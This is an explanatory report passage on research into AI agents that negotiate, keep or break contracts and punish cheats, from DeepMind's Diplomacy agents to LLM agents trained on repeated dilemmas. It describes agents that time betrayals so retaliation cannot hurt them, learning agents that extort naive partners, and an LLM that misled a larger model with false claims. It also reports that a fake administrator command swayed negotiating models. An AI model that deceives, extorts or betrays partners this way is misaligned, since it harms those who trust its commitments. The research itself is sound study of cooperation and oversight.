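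The large ratio comes mostly from the silent player's losses. Only one player can win, so if six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent agent, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent wins 6.3%. Seven equally good players would each win 14.3%, whether all or none of them negotiated. Contracts in Diplomacy therefore help the players who sign them against those who don't. Calhamer likewise writes that when two human players negotiate, they usually try to advance both their countries at the expense of others. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, everyone is better off when everyone keeps the agreement.

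It is also hard to say why Propose-Choose gave the larger advantage, because the two protocols differ in how agents reach a contract, what it covers and how agents evaluate it. Kramár and colleagues note that another type of contract might work better than a peace contract under Mutual Proposal.

### Two ways to break a contract

In their next experiments, Kramár and colleagues made the contracts non-binding, as agreements are in the ordinary game, and built two kinds of deviator. Both negotiate exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does and differ from it only in their moves.

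*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes the Simple Deviator as forgetting that it agreed to anything. It chooses its move as a silent agent would, and it doesn't expect the contract to change how its partner acts. It breaks a peace contract only when the move it would have made anyway is an attack. If all seven players were Simple Deviators, their negotiations would have no effect on the game.

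The Conditional Deviator checks each turn whether breaking its contract would pay:

1. It samples moves for its partner that comply with the contract, and ordinary moves for the players with whom it has no contract.
2. It samples moves for itself without any restriction and finds the one that gives it the best average chance of winning.
3. It does the same with moves that respect all of its contracts.
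4. If the best unrestricted move scores higher than the best contract-keeping move, it breaks the contract. Otherwise it keeps it.

Under Propose-Choose, the contract fixes every order, so there is only one move to consider in the third step. That move was a compromise with the partner, so a deviator that samples many other moves will often find one that suits it better.

Kramár and colleagues again tried every mixture, from one deviator and six Baseline Negotiators to six deviators and one negotiator. The Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the agents that always complied, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents. If a lone deviator won three times as often as each of its six honest opponents, it would win a third of all games, compared with one in seven for an average player.

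### Why trusting partners make deviation more profitable

Players in Diplomacy normally have to guess each other's orders. In one of Calhamer's examples, a Turkish fleet in the Ionian Sea threatens Naples and Tunis, which Italy owns, and Italy's only nearby fleet is in the Tyrrhenian Sea. Turkey captures a supply centre unless both fleets head for the same province and block each other. When both sides choose at random, Turkey succeeds half the time.

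Now suppose they sign a contract under which the Turkish fleet stays where it is and the Italian fleet goes to Naples. Turkey then knows that if Italy keeps its word, Tunis will be undefended and Turkey can take it for certain by breaking the contract.

A Conditional Deviator playing Turkey could find this attack because its simulations include the order that Italy promised. A Simple Deviator would have to guess Italy's order, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. The Simple Deviator benefits only because a neighbour that has agreed to peace won't attack it that turn, while it remains free to attack the neighbour. The Conditional Deviator's extra advantage depends on an honest partner. If Italy is also a deviator, it may break its promise and send its fleet to Tunis, in which case the attack fails.

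Baseline Negotiators also leave themselves exposed to betrayal. When they evaluate a contract, they simulate only moves in which the partner complies, so this risk never lowers the contract's score. A Negotiator may move an army away from the border it guards because nobody crosses that border in its simulations.

Human players face the same choice, according to Calhamer. Many keep a unit or two in reserve against a surprise attack by an ally. Those who keep none can send more units to the front, as can an ally that keeps the agreement, but they may lose everything if the ally attacks. An ally can therefore gain more by betraying a player who trusts it enough to keep no reserve.

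Players can limit this temptation through the terms they agree on. Calhamer recommends that neighbours promise to stay out of certain provinces along their shared border, usually ones without supply centres. A player who breaks such a promise captures no centre with the first move, so the victim has time to respond. DeepMind's peace contract gives less protection, because it allows a player to gather armies in empty provinces next to the other's supply centres and then attack a centre in a single move.

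The Baseline Negotiators' greatest weakness is that they never change how they treat a player that has cheated them. A negotiator detects the broken contract as soon as the players reveal their orders, and it will defend itself if the new position calls for that. But on the next turn, it considers the cheater's proposals just as it did before. In the deterrence condition, detection is certain (q = 1), but the later loss from punishment is zero, so any gain from deviating makes cheating worthwhile.

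Human opponents are less forgiving. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) warn that players who lie consistently will eventually have no willing allies. Calhamer advises attacking an ally only when the attack is strong enough to prevent retaliation, and never for the sake of one unit. The Conditional Deviator, by contrast, breaks a contract for any gain that its simulations find, however small, and it can break another with the same Baseline Negotiator on the next turn.

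## Do sanctions make honesty the best policy in Diplomacy?

Conditional Deviators won so often partly because Baseline Negotiators would sign a new contract with them the turn after being cheated. Kramár and colleagues therefore built two kinds of defensive agent. Both check after each turn whether a partner's move broke their contract. They behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks one, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

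When all players keep their contracts, this readiness to respond does not put defensive agents at a disadvantage, because seven of them play the same game as seven Baseline Negotiators. Defensive agents also never punish an innocent partner, because a program can check every move exactly.

### Refusing to deal with a cheat

A Binary Negotiator stops making contracts with a player that has cheated it, which Bachrach and Kramár call "a mild reaction". It never again proposes peace to that player under the Mutual Proposal protocol, or chooses a contract that involves the player under Propose-Choose. It attacks the player only when an attack is the best move for its own chances, not to harm the player.

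A shunned deviator still loses whatever it would have gained from later deals with the victim. It also can't cheat that victim again or know in advance what the victim will do. Once it has cheated all six opponents, it is as isolated as the silent agent that faced six negotiators and won only about 6% of games under Propose-Choose. It may do better than that agent, because it keeps the territory it gained through its betrayals.

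### Trying to make the cheat lose

A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to reduce the deviator's chance of winning. Before the betrayal, it picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning. Afterwards, it picks the move with the highest score on a different measure:

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

The number α sets how much the agent cares about hurting the deviator. At α = 0 it behaves like a Baseline Negotiator, and as α grows without limit, it cares only about making the deviator lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, which gives the two aims equal weight. Suppose a Sanctioning Agent has a choice between two moves, with these invented numbers:

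| | Sanctioner's chance | Deviator's chance | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Move B | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

An agent that didn't try to punish the deviator would choose move A. The Sanctioning Agent chooses move B, which lowers its own chance of winning by 0.02 and the deviator's by 0.10. It would make the same choice at any α above 0.2, the ratio of its own loss to the deviator's. At α = 1, it accepts a loss whenever the deviator loses more.

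The seven players' chances add up to 1, so the 0.12 that these two players lose goes to the other five. The victim pays for the punishment, and the bystanders collect the benefit. In fact, a little algebra shows that ranking moves by the score at α = 1 is the same as ranking them by

own chance of winning + ½ × bystanders' combined chance of winning.

A Sanctioning Agent that a player has cheated therefore acts as if a bystander's victory were worth half as much as its own. If several players have cheated it, it subtracts all of their chances of winning from its own, and the bystanders are the players who haven't cheated it.

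The grudge makes no difference to the sanctioner's moves when only the sanctioner and the deviator still have a real chance of winning, because each already wants the other to lose. It also makes no difference if all six opponents have cheated the sanctioner, because there are no bystanders left to favour.

A Sanctioning Agent also uses the new score when it negotiates with third parties. Under Mutual Proposal, it uses the score to decide whom to offer peace, so it may make peace with one neighbour to free units to fight the deviator. Under Propose-Choose, it makes its proposals as before but uses the new score to choose among the contracts on offer. It never breaks a contract itself, even to punish a deviator.

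### Does constant cheating still pay?

Kramár and colleagues played Conditional Deviators against each kind of defensive agent, again in every mixture from one deviator to six. Against Baseline Negotiators, the deviators had won two to three times as often as their honest opponents. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced this advantage under both protocols, and in some mixtures they won more often than the deviators. With only a few Binary Negotiators in the game, the deviators could still win more often.

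Sanctioning Agents did better still. In games with one, two or three deviators, where the sanctioners were in the majority, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioner. Sanctioning hurt the sanctioners more as the number of deviators rose.

The number of deviators matters for both defences. A lone Binary Negotiator among six deviators soon has nobody left to make deals with, while the deviators continue to make contracts with one another and honour the ones that suit them. For Sanctioning Agents, much depends on whether the bystanders are sanctioners or deviators. In the example above, if there is only one deviator in the game, all five bystanders are sanctioners. Together they gain 0.12 and the victim loses 0.02, so the honest players gain 0.10 overall. If the victim is the only sanctioner, the 0.12 goes to five other deviators that have not yet cheated it.

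These games show that punishment can make cheating unprofitable, but not that it deters cheating, because the deviators never reacted to the threat. A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for any gain it finds, so it usually sets off retaliation early in the game. A more patient deviator might do better by waiting until retaliation could no longer hurt it.

### A deviator that picks its moment

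Kramár and colleagues built such an agent and called it the Learned Deviator. It can cheat each Sanctioning Agent only once, since a victim never signs another contract with it. It therefore tries to choose the best moment to betray each one, using two quantities it calculates every turn.

The immediate gain, φ, is how much an agent's best unrestricted move would raise its chance of winning compared with its best contract-keeping move. If the agent would have a 46% chance of winning by breaking a contract and a 41% chance by keeping its contracts, φ is 0.05.

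The other is its opponents' power to retaliate, ψ. The agent looks at the position that the betrayal would probably lead to and finds the strongest of its current contract partners. Then it takes the smaller of two numbers:

ψ = min(strongest partner's chance of winning, combined chance of the other five)

Three invented positions show how this works:

| Position after the betrayal | Deviator | Strongest partner | Other five combined | ψ |
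|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partners are weak | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The partner and the others are both strong | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the partner is a serious rival | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Weak partners want revenge but have few units to take it with. A partner that is the deviator's only serious rival has the units, but it was already trying to stop the deviator from winning. The algebra for α = 1 supports this second part of the definition, because a grudge changes nothing when only two players are competing to win. Retaliation is most dangerous between these two cases, when the victim is strong but would otherwise have had other opponents to worry about.

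In Duffy and colleagues' games between language models, each model rated its relationship with every other player, from enemy to ally. The ratings a player received typically fell as its military grew, so a player close to winning may have little goodwill left to lose by cheating.

The Learned Deviator behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until the first turn on which φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. For example, with thresholds of 0.03 for φ and 0.10 for ψ, an agent that could gain 0.05 would cheat in the first and third positions in the table but not in the second.

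The "learning" was a grid search for the best pair of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues tested each pair on the grid in more than 40,000 games, with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, and ranked the pairs by comparing the deviator's win rate with that of the sanctioners. In these games the agents sampled half as many moves in their simulations as in the earlier tests.

### How much the best deviator gained

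With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator almost never cheated:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Win rate relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Average turn of deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a deviation that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

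An advantage of 1.7% is tiny. If every game has a winner, the Learned Deviator won about 14.5% of games instead of an equal share of 14.3%, so betrayal brought it roughly two extra wins per thousand games. Under Propose-Choose, it gained about one extra win per thousand.

Even this may overstate the gain. Over 40,000 games, luck typically moves a win rate of 14% by nearly 0.2 percentage points, about as much as the Learned Deviator gained. Picking the best of many pairs also favours those that got lucky. And the search was unlikely to end with a deviator that did worse than the sanctioners, because a deviator with thresholds strict enough to rule out every betrayal plays exactly as they do. Complete honesty may therefore have been just as good as the best deviation in the grid.

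A long alliance consists of dozens of one-turn contracts, so a single betrayal at the end barely lowers the rate of honoured contracts. An agent that makes one contract a turn, keeps the first 92 and breaks the 93rd has honoured 98.9% of them, even if the betrayal wins it the game. The figures of 99.8% and 99.7% show that betrayals were rare, as Kramár and colleagues also say, but they don't measure how much harm each one did.

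Betrayal alone also did not produce the 53% win rate. The Learned Deviator cheats only when the gain is large and its partners can do little in response, and a player in that position is often already winning. If it cheated in one game out of twenty, an overall gain of 0.2 percentage points would mean that cheating raised its chance of winning those games by about 4 points, from about 49% to 53%.

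On average, the betrayals left 17 to 19 turns for retaliation, so the Learned Deviator wasn't simply waiting for the last turn. A fixed last turn would have encouraged that, but the underlying silent agents had trained without one. Anthony and colleagues ended their training games in a draw with a probability of 5% a year after the second year, so an agent couldn't plan to betray on the last turn. However, a player can also end a game of Diplomacy by winning it, and a betrayal that leads quickly to the eighteenth supply centre leaves the other players less time to respond.

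Kramár and colleagues find it striking that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises for a long time and then breaking one at a crucial moment late in the game. They suggest that the design of Diplomacy rewards this, but their own design also encouraged it. They designed the Learned Deviator to check for a large gain and weak partners, which is close to Calhamer's advice to attack an ally only when it won't be able to hit back. The search found the thresholds for these conditions, which had to be very strict with six sanctioners in the game.

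### Why sanctioning is only nearly stable

Kramár and colleagues considered whether seven Sanctioning Agents would have a reason to change their behaviour if they could. The agents might start to break contracts, or they might stop punishing others because punishing also hurts the punisher. The researchers conclude that the population is only at a near-equilibrium, whereas the repeated prisoner's dilemma can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium.

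Anthony and colleagues define a near-equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, in the standard way, as a set of strategies in which no player can raise its win rate by more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Taken at face value, the Learned Deviator's results imply that ε is at least about 0.002, because a player that switches from sanctioning to well-timed betrayal raises its win rate by 0.2 percentage points, and a cleverer deviator might gain more.

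A punisher has an incentive to stop because it gains nothing from punishing within the same game. By the time the Sanctioning Agent chooses move B over move A, the betrayal has already happened and the two players won't sign another contract. Choosing B lowers its chance of winning by 0.02 and benefits the bystanders. An agent that quietly stopped punishing would avoid that loss and still be protected by the other sanctioners, which is second-order free-riding. The threat works in the experiment because the agents can't reconsider it, much as Colin's threat against Rowena would work if he were unable to give in.

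A few free-riders would do little damage, since they would barely affect a deviator tuned against the whole population. But as more agents stopped punishing, deviators would start to benefit from looser thresholds, and betrayals would become more common. Each remaining sanctioner would then have to punish more often, giving it a stronger reason to stop. Bachrach and Kramár warn that these incentives can gradually erode cooperation and suggest that repeated games or reputation systems may be needed to prevent this.

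Shunning is milder than sanctioning, but it may be easier to sustain. A player that has cheated once and will do so again is a bad partner, so a Binary Negotiator often protects its own interests by refusing to deal with it. The victim loses something by refusing only if the cheat would have kept its later contracts. Game theorists would find this threat more credible than a Sanctioning Agent's, although Kramár and colleagues tuned the Learned Deviator only against sanctioners.

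"Near-equilibrium" here also refers only to choices about honesty and punishment. The underlying agents have clear weaknesses in the rest of the game. When Anthony and colleagues designed opponents to exploit their trained networks, the strongest won 48% of games against six copies of the same network, without any negotiation. The negotiating agents use a one-turn search that makes them harder to exploit, but they can still be exploited. A player with better tactics could gain far more than 0.2 percentage points while keeping every contract.

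### What the experiment left out

The sanctions in these games could have been stronger in some ways. Only the wronged party retaliated. If a deviator cheated Italy, Germany still trusted it and would sign a contract with it on the next turn, so the deviator could cheat its partners one by one. Among people, Italy would probably have told the others. The agents also kept no memory between games, so a deviator that had won by treachery began the next one with a clean record. Kramár and colleagues expect that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

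In other ways the conditions favoured enforcement. The contracts were lists of permitted moves, so no agent could break one by misunderstanding it. Language models, by contrast, sometimes write invalid orders. A Sanctioning Agent would have treated an ally's invalid support order as a betrayal and held it against the ally until the end of the game, which is sensible only when mistakes are rare.

The Sanctioning Agents also could not be persuaded by argument, since they exchanged only contracts. Language models may be easier to sway. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey a single round of negotiation to change their minds. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies reduced their hostility more often than appeals to reason, fairness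 or empathy, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time.

The researchers had set up the position so that those powers were hostile, so the experiment doesn't show how long a language model would stay hostile after a broken promise. It does suggest that a deviator could sometimes escape punishment by lying again. Later research on sanctions among language models has mostly used simpler settings than Diplomacy. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most studies of such institutions use markets or matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs fit in a small table.

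The DeepMind agents could adapt very little. Kramár and colleagues programmed the retaliation, fixed its strength and tuned only the timing of betrayal. They left the policy and value networks unchanged after training in silent games, where no player ever retaliated for a broken contract. A Learned Deviator's estimate of its chance of winning after a betrayal therefore ignores the coming punishment, which ψ accounts for only roughly. A deviator that retrained its networks against sanctioners could judge the danger better and might find profitable betrayals that the two thresholds miss. Sanctioning Agents that could retrain might find ways to punish that are less harmful to themselves, or they might stop punishing altogether.

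## Can agents learn to retaliate without being programmed to?

The sanctioning agents in Diplomacy retaliated because DeepMind's researchers had programmed them to. An agent might learn to retaliate from the results of its own actions, but this rarely happens with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two agents that learn independently in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting in every round, even when future rewards carry enough weight that reciprocating would give both a higher total reward.

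### Why independent learners end up defecting

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are each three points lower than those in the table at the start of this report. The scores below have the three points added back, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 a round and mutual defection 1.

Each agent's strategy consists of its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Such a strategy can express tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. Each round counted 0.96 times as much as the one before, far above the 1/2 at which keeping an agreement becomes worthwhile, but ordinary learners still averaged only 1.02 points.

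Foerster and colleagues call such an agent a naive learner. It adjusts its five probabilities in whatever direction would raise its own score if the partner's strategy stayed the same. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point in the current round, whatever the partner does, and the partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Suppose the partner responds only to the agent's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by r after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating now adds an expected 0.96 × 2r points in the next round, which exceeds the 1 point lost only if r is above 0.52. A partner that starts with both probabilities picked at random has about a one in nine chance of reacting this strongly.

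Most new agents therefore face a partner against which defection earns more, so they learn to defect. The partner learns the same, and soon both defect whatever the other does. The naive learner is right about its partner's present strategy but wrongly treats it as fixed, when the partner is learning too. If the learner retaliated more, the partner would next adjust towards cooperation, but it doesn't take this into account.

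### Two early methods for shaping a partner

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA after the initials of the paper's title, was to put the partner's learning into the calculation. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent works in two steps:

1. It predicts the partner's next adjustment, assuming that the partner is a naive learner: Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
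2. It changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own score after the partner has made that adjustment.

Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent's update gains an extra term, proportional to

∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first factor measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's strategy. The second measures how the agent's own strategy affects the direction in which the partner learns. If the agent would benefit from more cooperation, and retaliating makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner, the product of the two factors favours retaliation.

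This rule does not include punishment, but pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged 1.94 points. However, an agent needed to know its partner's strategy and payoffs, or estimate the strategy from past moves, which worked less well. When two LOLA agents met, each also wrongly assumed that the other was naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn.

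This can be disastrous in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses a point to the other. If neither swerves, both lose 100. A LOLA agent learns to drive straight so that its partner will learn to swerve. That works against a naive learner, but *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two LOLA agents paired with each other lost an average of about 86 points each.

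Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, does without a model of how the partner learns. It treats the partner's training as one long game, in which each turn is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each turn, the partner learns in its own way and M-FOS chooses its next strategy. Its reward is its total score over 100 such turns, so it can learn by trial and error which behavior makes a partner more cooperative later. When Lu and colleagues gradually replaced naive partners with other M-FOS agents during training, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged 1.99.

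Both methods are now outdated. They worked on strategies defined by a few numbers or on small neural networks, and LOLA's extra term requires too much computation for a language model.

### Training language models on repeated dilemmas

Language models start out with some human habits of cooperation, but Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes them. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and every model became greedy in all three of the repeated two-player games tested: the prisoner's dilemma, a game with conversation called Trust-and-Split, and a game of dividing hats, books and balls.

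In each round of Trust-and-Split, both players receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both secretly claim a share of ten coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game scales them down proportionally. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so each player can always tell whether the other lied.

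If the player with the winning hand takes every coin, the players earn 100 and 0, which averages to 50 each as the hands change. If both claim everything, they earn 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand can gain 5 points by claiming every coin, or up to 10 if it also lies about its hand and its partner believes the lie. If the partner responds with greedy claims from then on, the cheat loses an average of 22.5 points in each later round. Under the deterrence condition, neither kind of cheating is worthwhile once δ is above about 0.31.

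Ordinary training still made the agents greedy. They told each other truthfully which hand they held, and then both claimed all the coins. Training can therefore stop agents from treating a partner well without making them less truthful.

Piche and colleagues then tried a newer shaping method, Advantage Alignment, which is cheap enough for language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second quantity to each action's advantage:

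β × γ × (the partner's advantage from the action) × (the sum of the agent's own recent advantages).

Here γ is the weight on future rounds, which also makes older advantages count for less in the sum, and β sets the strength of the effect. Training reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. This comes close to programming retaliation into the training, though not into the agent, which still has to learn what helps or hurts its partner. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't.

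They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, eight times with this method. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "greedy" agents had ordinary training, and the "generous" ones learned to maximise both players' combined score.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
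| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners and did much better with each other. In one game, an opponent with the losing hand claimed too much. The agent responded with its own greedy claim in round 7 and began cooperating again in round 9, after the opponent did.

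Two of the eight training runs still ended with greedy agents, which lowered the average to 41.6. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The method also failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, which began to produce malformed text in all three attempts.

Piche and colleagues also tested deterrence directly. They froze the retaliating agents and trained new agents against them, rewarding each new agent only for its own points. The new agents learned to cooperate. They could change both what they said and what they claimed, so this is a broader test than the search for a profitable betrayal in Diplomacy, where the deviator could adjust only two thresholds.

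Piche and colleagues also trained a newcomer against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. The newcomer learned to exploit the model within about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also from 2025, ended in similar exploitation. Much of the smaller model's protection came from its readiness to retaliate.

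None of this research measures whether agents keep explicit promises. Agents can make promises in Trust-and-Split, but Piche and colleagues scored only the points agents earned. The other learning experiments described here have no conversation, so the defections that agents retaliate against don't break any agreement. The results bear on promises only if agents would respond to a broken promise as they do to these defections.

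### When shaping becomes extortion

An agent that has learned to reward and punish can also use this ability to demand more than an equal share. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma do this reliably. An extortioner responds to its partner's moves so that its own gain over mutual defection is always, say, three times the partner's. The partner still does best by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in about five rounds out of seven and earns 2.29 points a round, while the partner earns 1.43. The partner accepts this because it would earn only 1 point a round from mutual defection.

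According to Lu and colleagues, M-FOS was the first learning method to discover such a strategy. It averaged 2.29 against an opponent that calculated the best reply to each new strategy. Against a naive learner, which adjusts only gradually, M-FOS averaged 2.49, while the learner averaged 0.86, less than it would have earned by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. It also exploited LOLA, but only when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. When they used a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS and LOLA ended near mutual cooperation.

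Language models can learn this too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, which chose each move with a single word or letter and sent no messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and scoring 1 point each a round. The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. The pair played five games of 20 rounds. The opponent updated after each game, while the shaper updated only after all five and also saw a running count of past results. The shaper ended with 3.96 points a round, nearly the maximum, and its opponent with 0.10.

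The same method produced cooperation when the incentives favoured it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, but with a shaper both players averaged 3.96. A shaper also led to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the payoffs to make mutual cooperation the game's best result.

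A newer method doesn't need a hand-written learning rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network determines how the agent changes its strategy after each 20-round match. The network's only inputs are the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's score over a long series of matches.

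By the end of a 50-match series in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated with this agent in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed each series with the agent using its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how the agent kept changing its strategy, and examining only the final strategy would not have revealed it.

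Two copies of the agent, by contrast, cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds. A developer who tested the agent only against copies of itself would conclude it was safe to deal with. Part of this cooperation came from the training, which gave each copy the average of their two scores, so neither could gain by exploiting the other.

Extortion can also turn into cooperation without such help if both sides attempt it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next as language models do, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with random strategies, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had. The learners ended up cooperating with each other, but they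 defected when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing or removed the simple programs.

Weis and colleagues took the process apart to find out why:

1. They trained an agent against the simple programs alone. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
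3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

Cooperation arose here because each side could put pressure on the other. A partner that adapts but has not learned to push back is in the same position as the frozen agent in the second step. Even Piche and colleagues' retaliating agents took somewhat more than an equal share from the generous ones (last row of their table).

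### Learned punishments and credible threats

An agent may punish others during training, and this may deter them, even if carrying out the punishment isn't rational for the agent. Subgame perfection requires that carrying out a threat be the agent's best choice even after somebody has deviated. Piche and colleagues showed that cooperation was the best reply to their retaliating agents, but not that retaliation was those agents' own best choice. This matters less in their games because retaliating doesn't reduce an agent's immediate payoff. An agent with the losing hand gets 5 extra points by claiming every coin, while its partner loses 50.

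van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, ran the full test on learning agents. Their agents are not language models, and simply store an estimated value for each choice in each situation. Two of them take turns to make a modest or a demanding proposal, which the other can support, let pass or veto. Vetoing a demanding proposal brings an immediate gain, but some vetoes lead to a period of punishment. Each proposal that passes during this period has a 65% chance of restoring normal relations. The conduct to be deterred is therefore obstruction, not a broken promise, and the game doesn't cover whether anyone carries out what has passed.

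They trained 1,000 pairs for two million rounds at each of many settings. They then wrote down each agent's most likely choice in every situation and checked these rules in two ways. A path check looked for profitable changes only in situations that the pair would actually reach from normal play. A full audit covered every situation, including punishments that hardly ever happened. With a continuation probability of 23/24, and agents that began training with all values at zero, the results were:

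| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final rounds in which a proposal passed | 95.1% |
| Pairs that passed the path check | 88.9% |
| Pairs that passed the full audit | 0.3% |

Almost all of these pairs cooperated well, but almost none had rules that both agents would have been wise to follow after a dispute. This is probably because punishment made up only 0.1% of the final training rounds, which gave the agents little chance to learn its value, although van Elteren and Kleshnina did not isolate this cause from others. The result also depends on the training. When agents began with optimistic values, 38% to 39% of pairs passed the full audit. When the researchers extended the training of 100 of the original pairs to 200 million rounds, 26% of them passed.

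Some agents learned part of a credible arrangement. In one such arrangement, during punishment, one agent keeps making demanding proposals and vetoes the other's, while the other makes modest proposals and gives way. At one setting, 52.2% of pairs matched the main features of these roles. At a continuation probability of 23/24, 75 pairs matched them, but none of the 75 passed the full audit because their rules were wrong elsewhere.

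A long future can even weaken a threat. If both agents follow the same rule and back it with vetoes during punishment, the threat is credible only when the continuation probability is between about 0.22 and 0.34. Above that range, an agent does better by letting a demanding proposal pass during punishment, because this may restore a relationship that is now worth more. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a longer future only makes grim trigger more effective. When van Elteren and Kleshnina started 600 pairs of learning agents on the credible rule, all of them abandoned it within 300 rounds.

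An irrational threat may be good enough for an agent that has stopped learning, because the agent will carry it out anyway, but an agent that keeps learning may drop the threat after having to use it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina imposed 100 disputes on the pairs whose values started at zero. Afterwards, 18.6% of agents would still veto, during punishment, the kind of proposal they would make themselves, compared with 38.8% in pairs that had trained for just as long without the disputes. Both groups reached agreement equally often, so a developer who monitored only the agreement rate would not have noticed that the threat was disappearing. The decline largely vanished when the starting values were optimistic.

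### Learning from punishments that everyone can see

If agents are bad at learning to punish because they rarely see punishment, more practice might help. In an older experiment that fits this idea, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*) trained agents to forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, which made it hard for an agent to discover what had harmed it. An agent learned to avoid the poisonous berries sooner when other agents punished it for eating them.

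Köster and colleagues then added a taboo against a harmless berry. Agents learned to punish violations, and to comply with both taboos, faster and more stably. The pointless rule probably helps because it creates more occasions to punish and be punished, though it also leads agents to avoid berries they could safely eat.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let every agent see every punishment in the group. Each agent used these events to train a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved. Groups of such agents developed shared norms, some of which helped them act together. These norms concerned conduct in general, and neither experiment involved promises. Vinitsky and colleagues also gave their agents a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproved of, so the agents had to learn which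 behaviour to punish but not whether punishing was worthwhile.

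## Will agents pay to punish on behalf of others?

Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a built-in motivation to punish. Without it, each agent may leave the others to punish a cheat and bear the loss of doing so. Whether this second-order free-riding lets the cheat go unpunished depends on how much the punisher loses and how long the group will stay together.

### Five agents and one cheat

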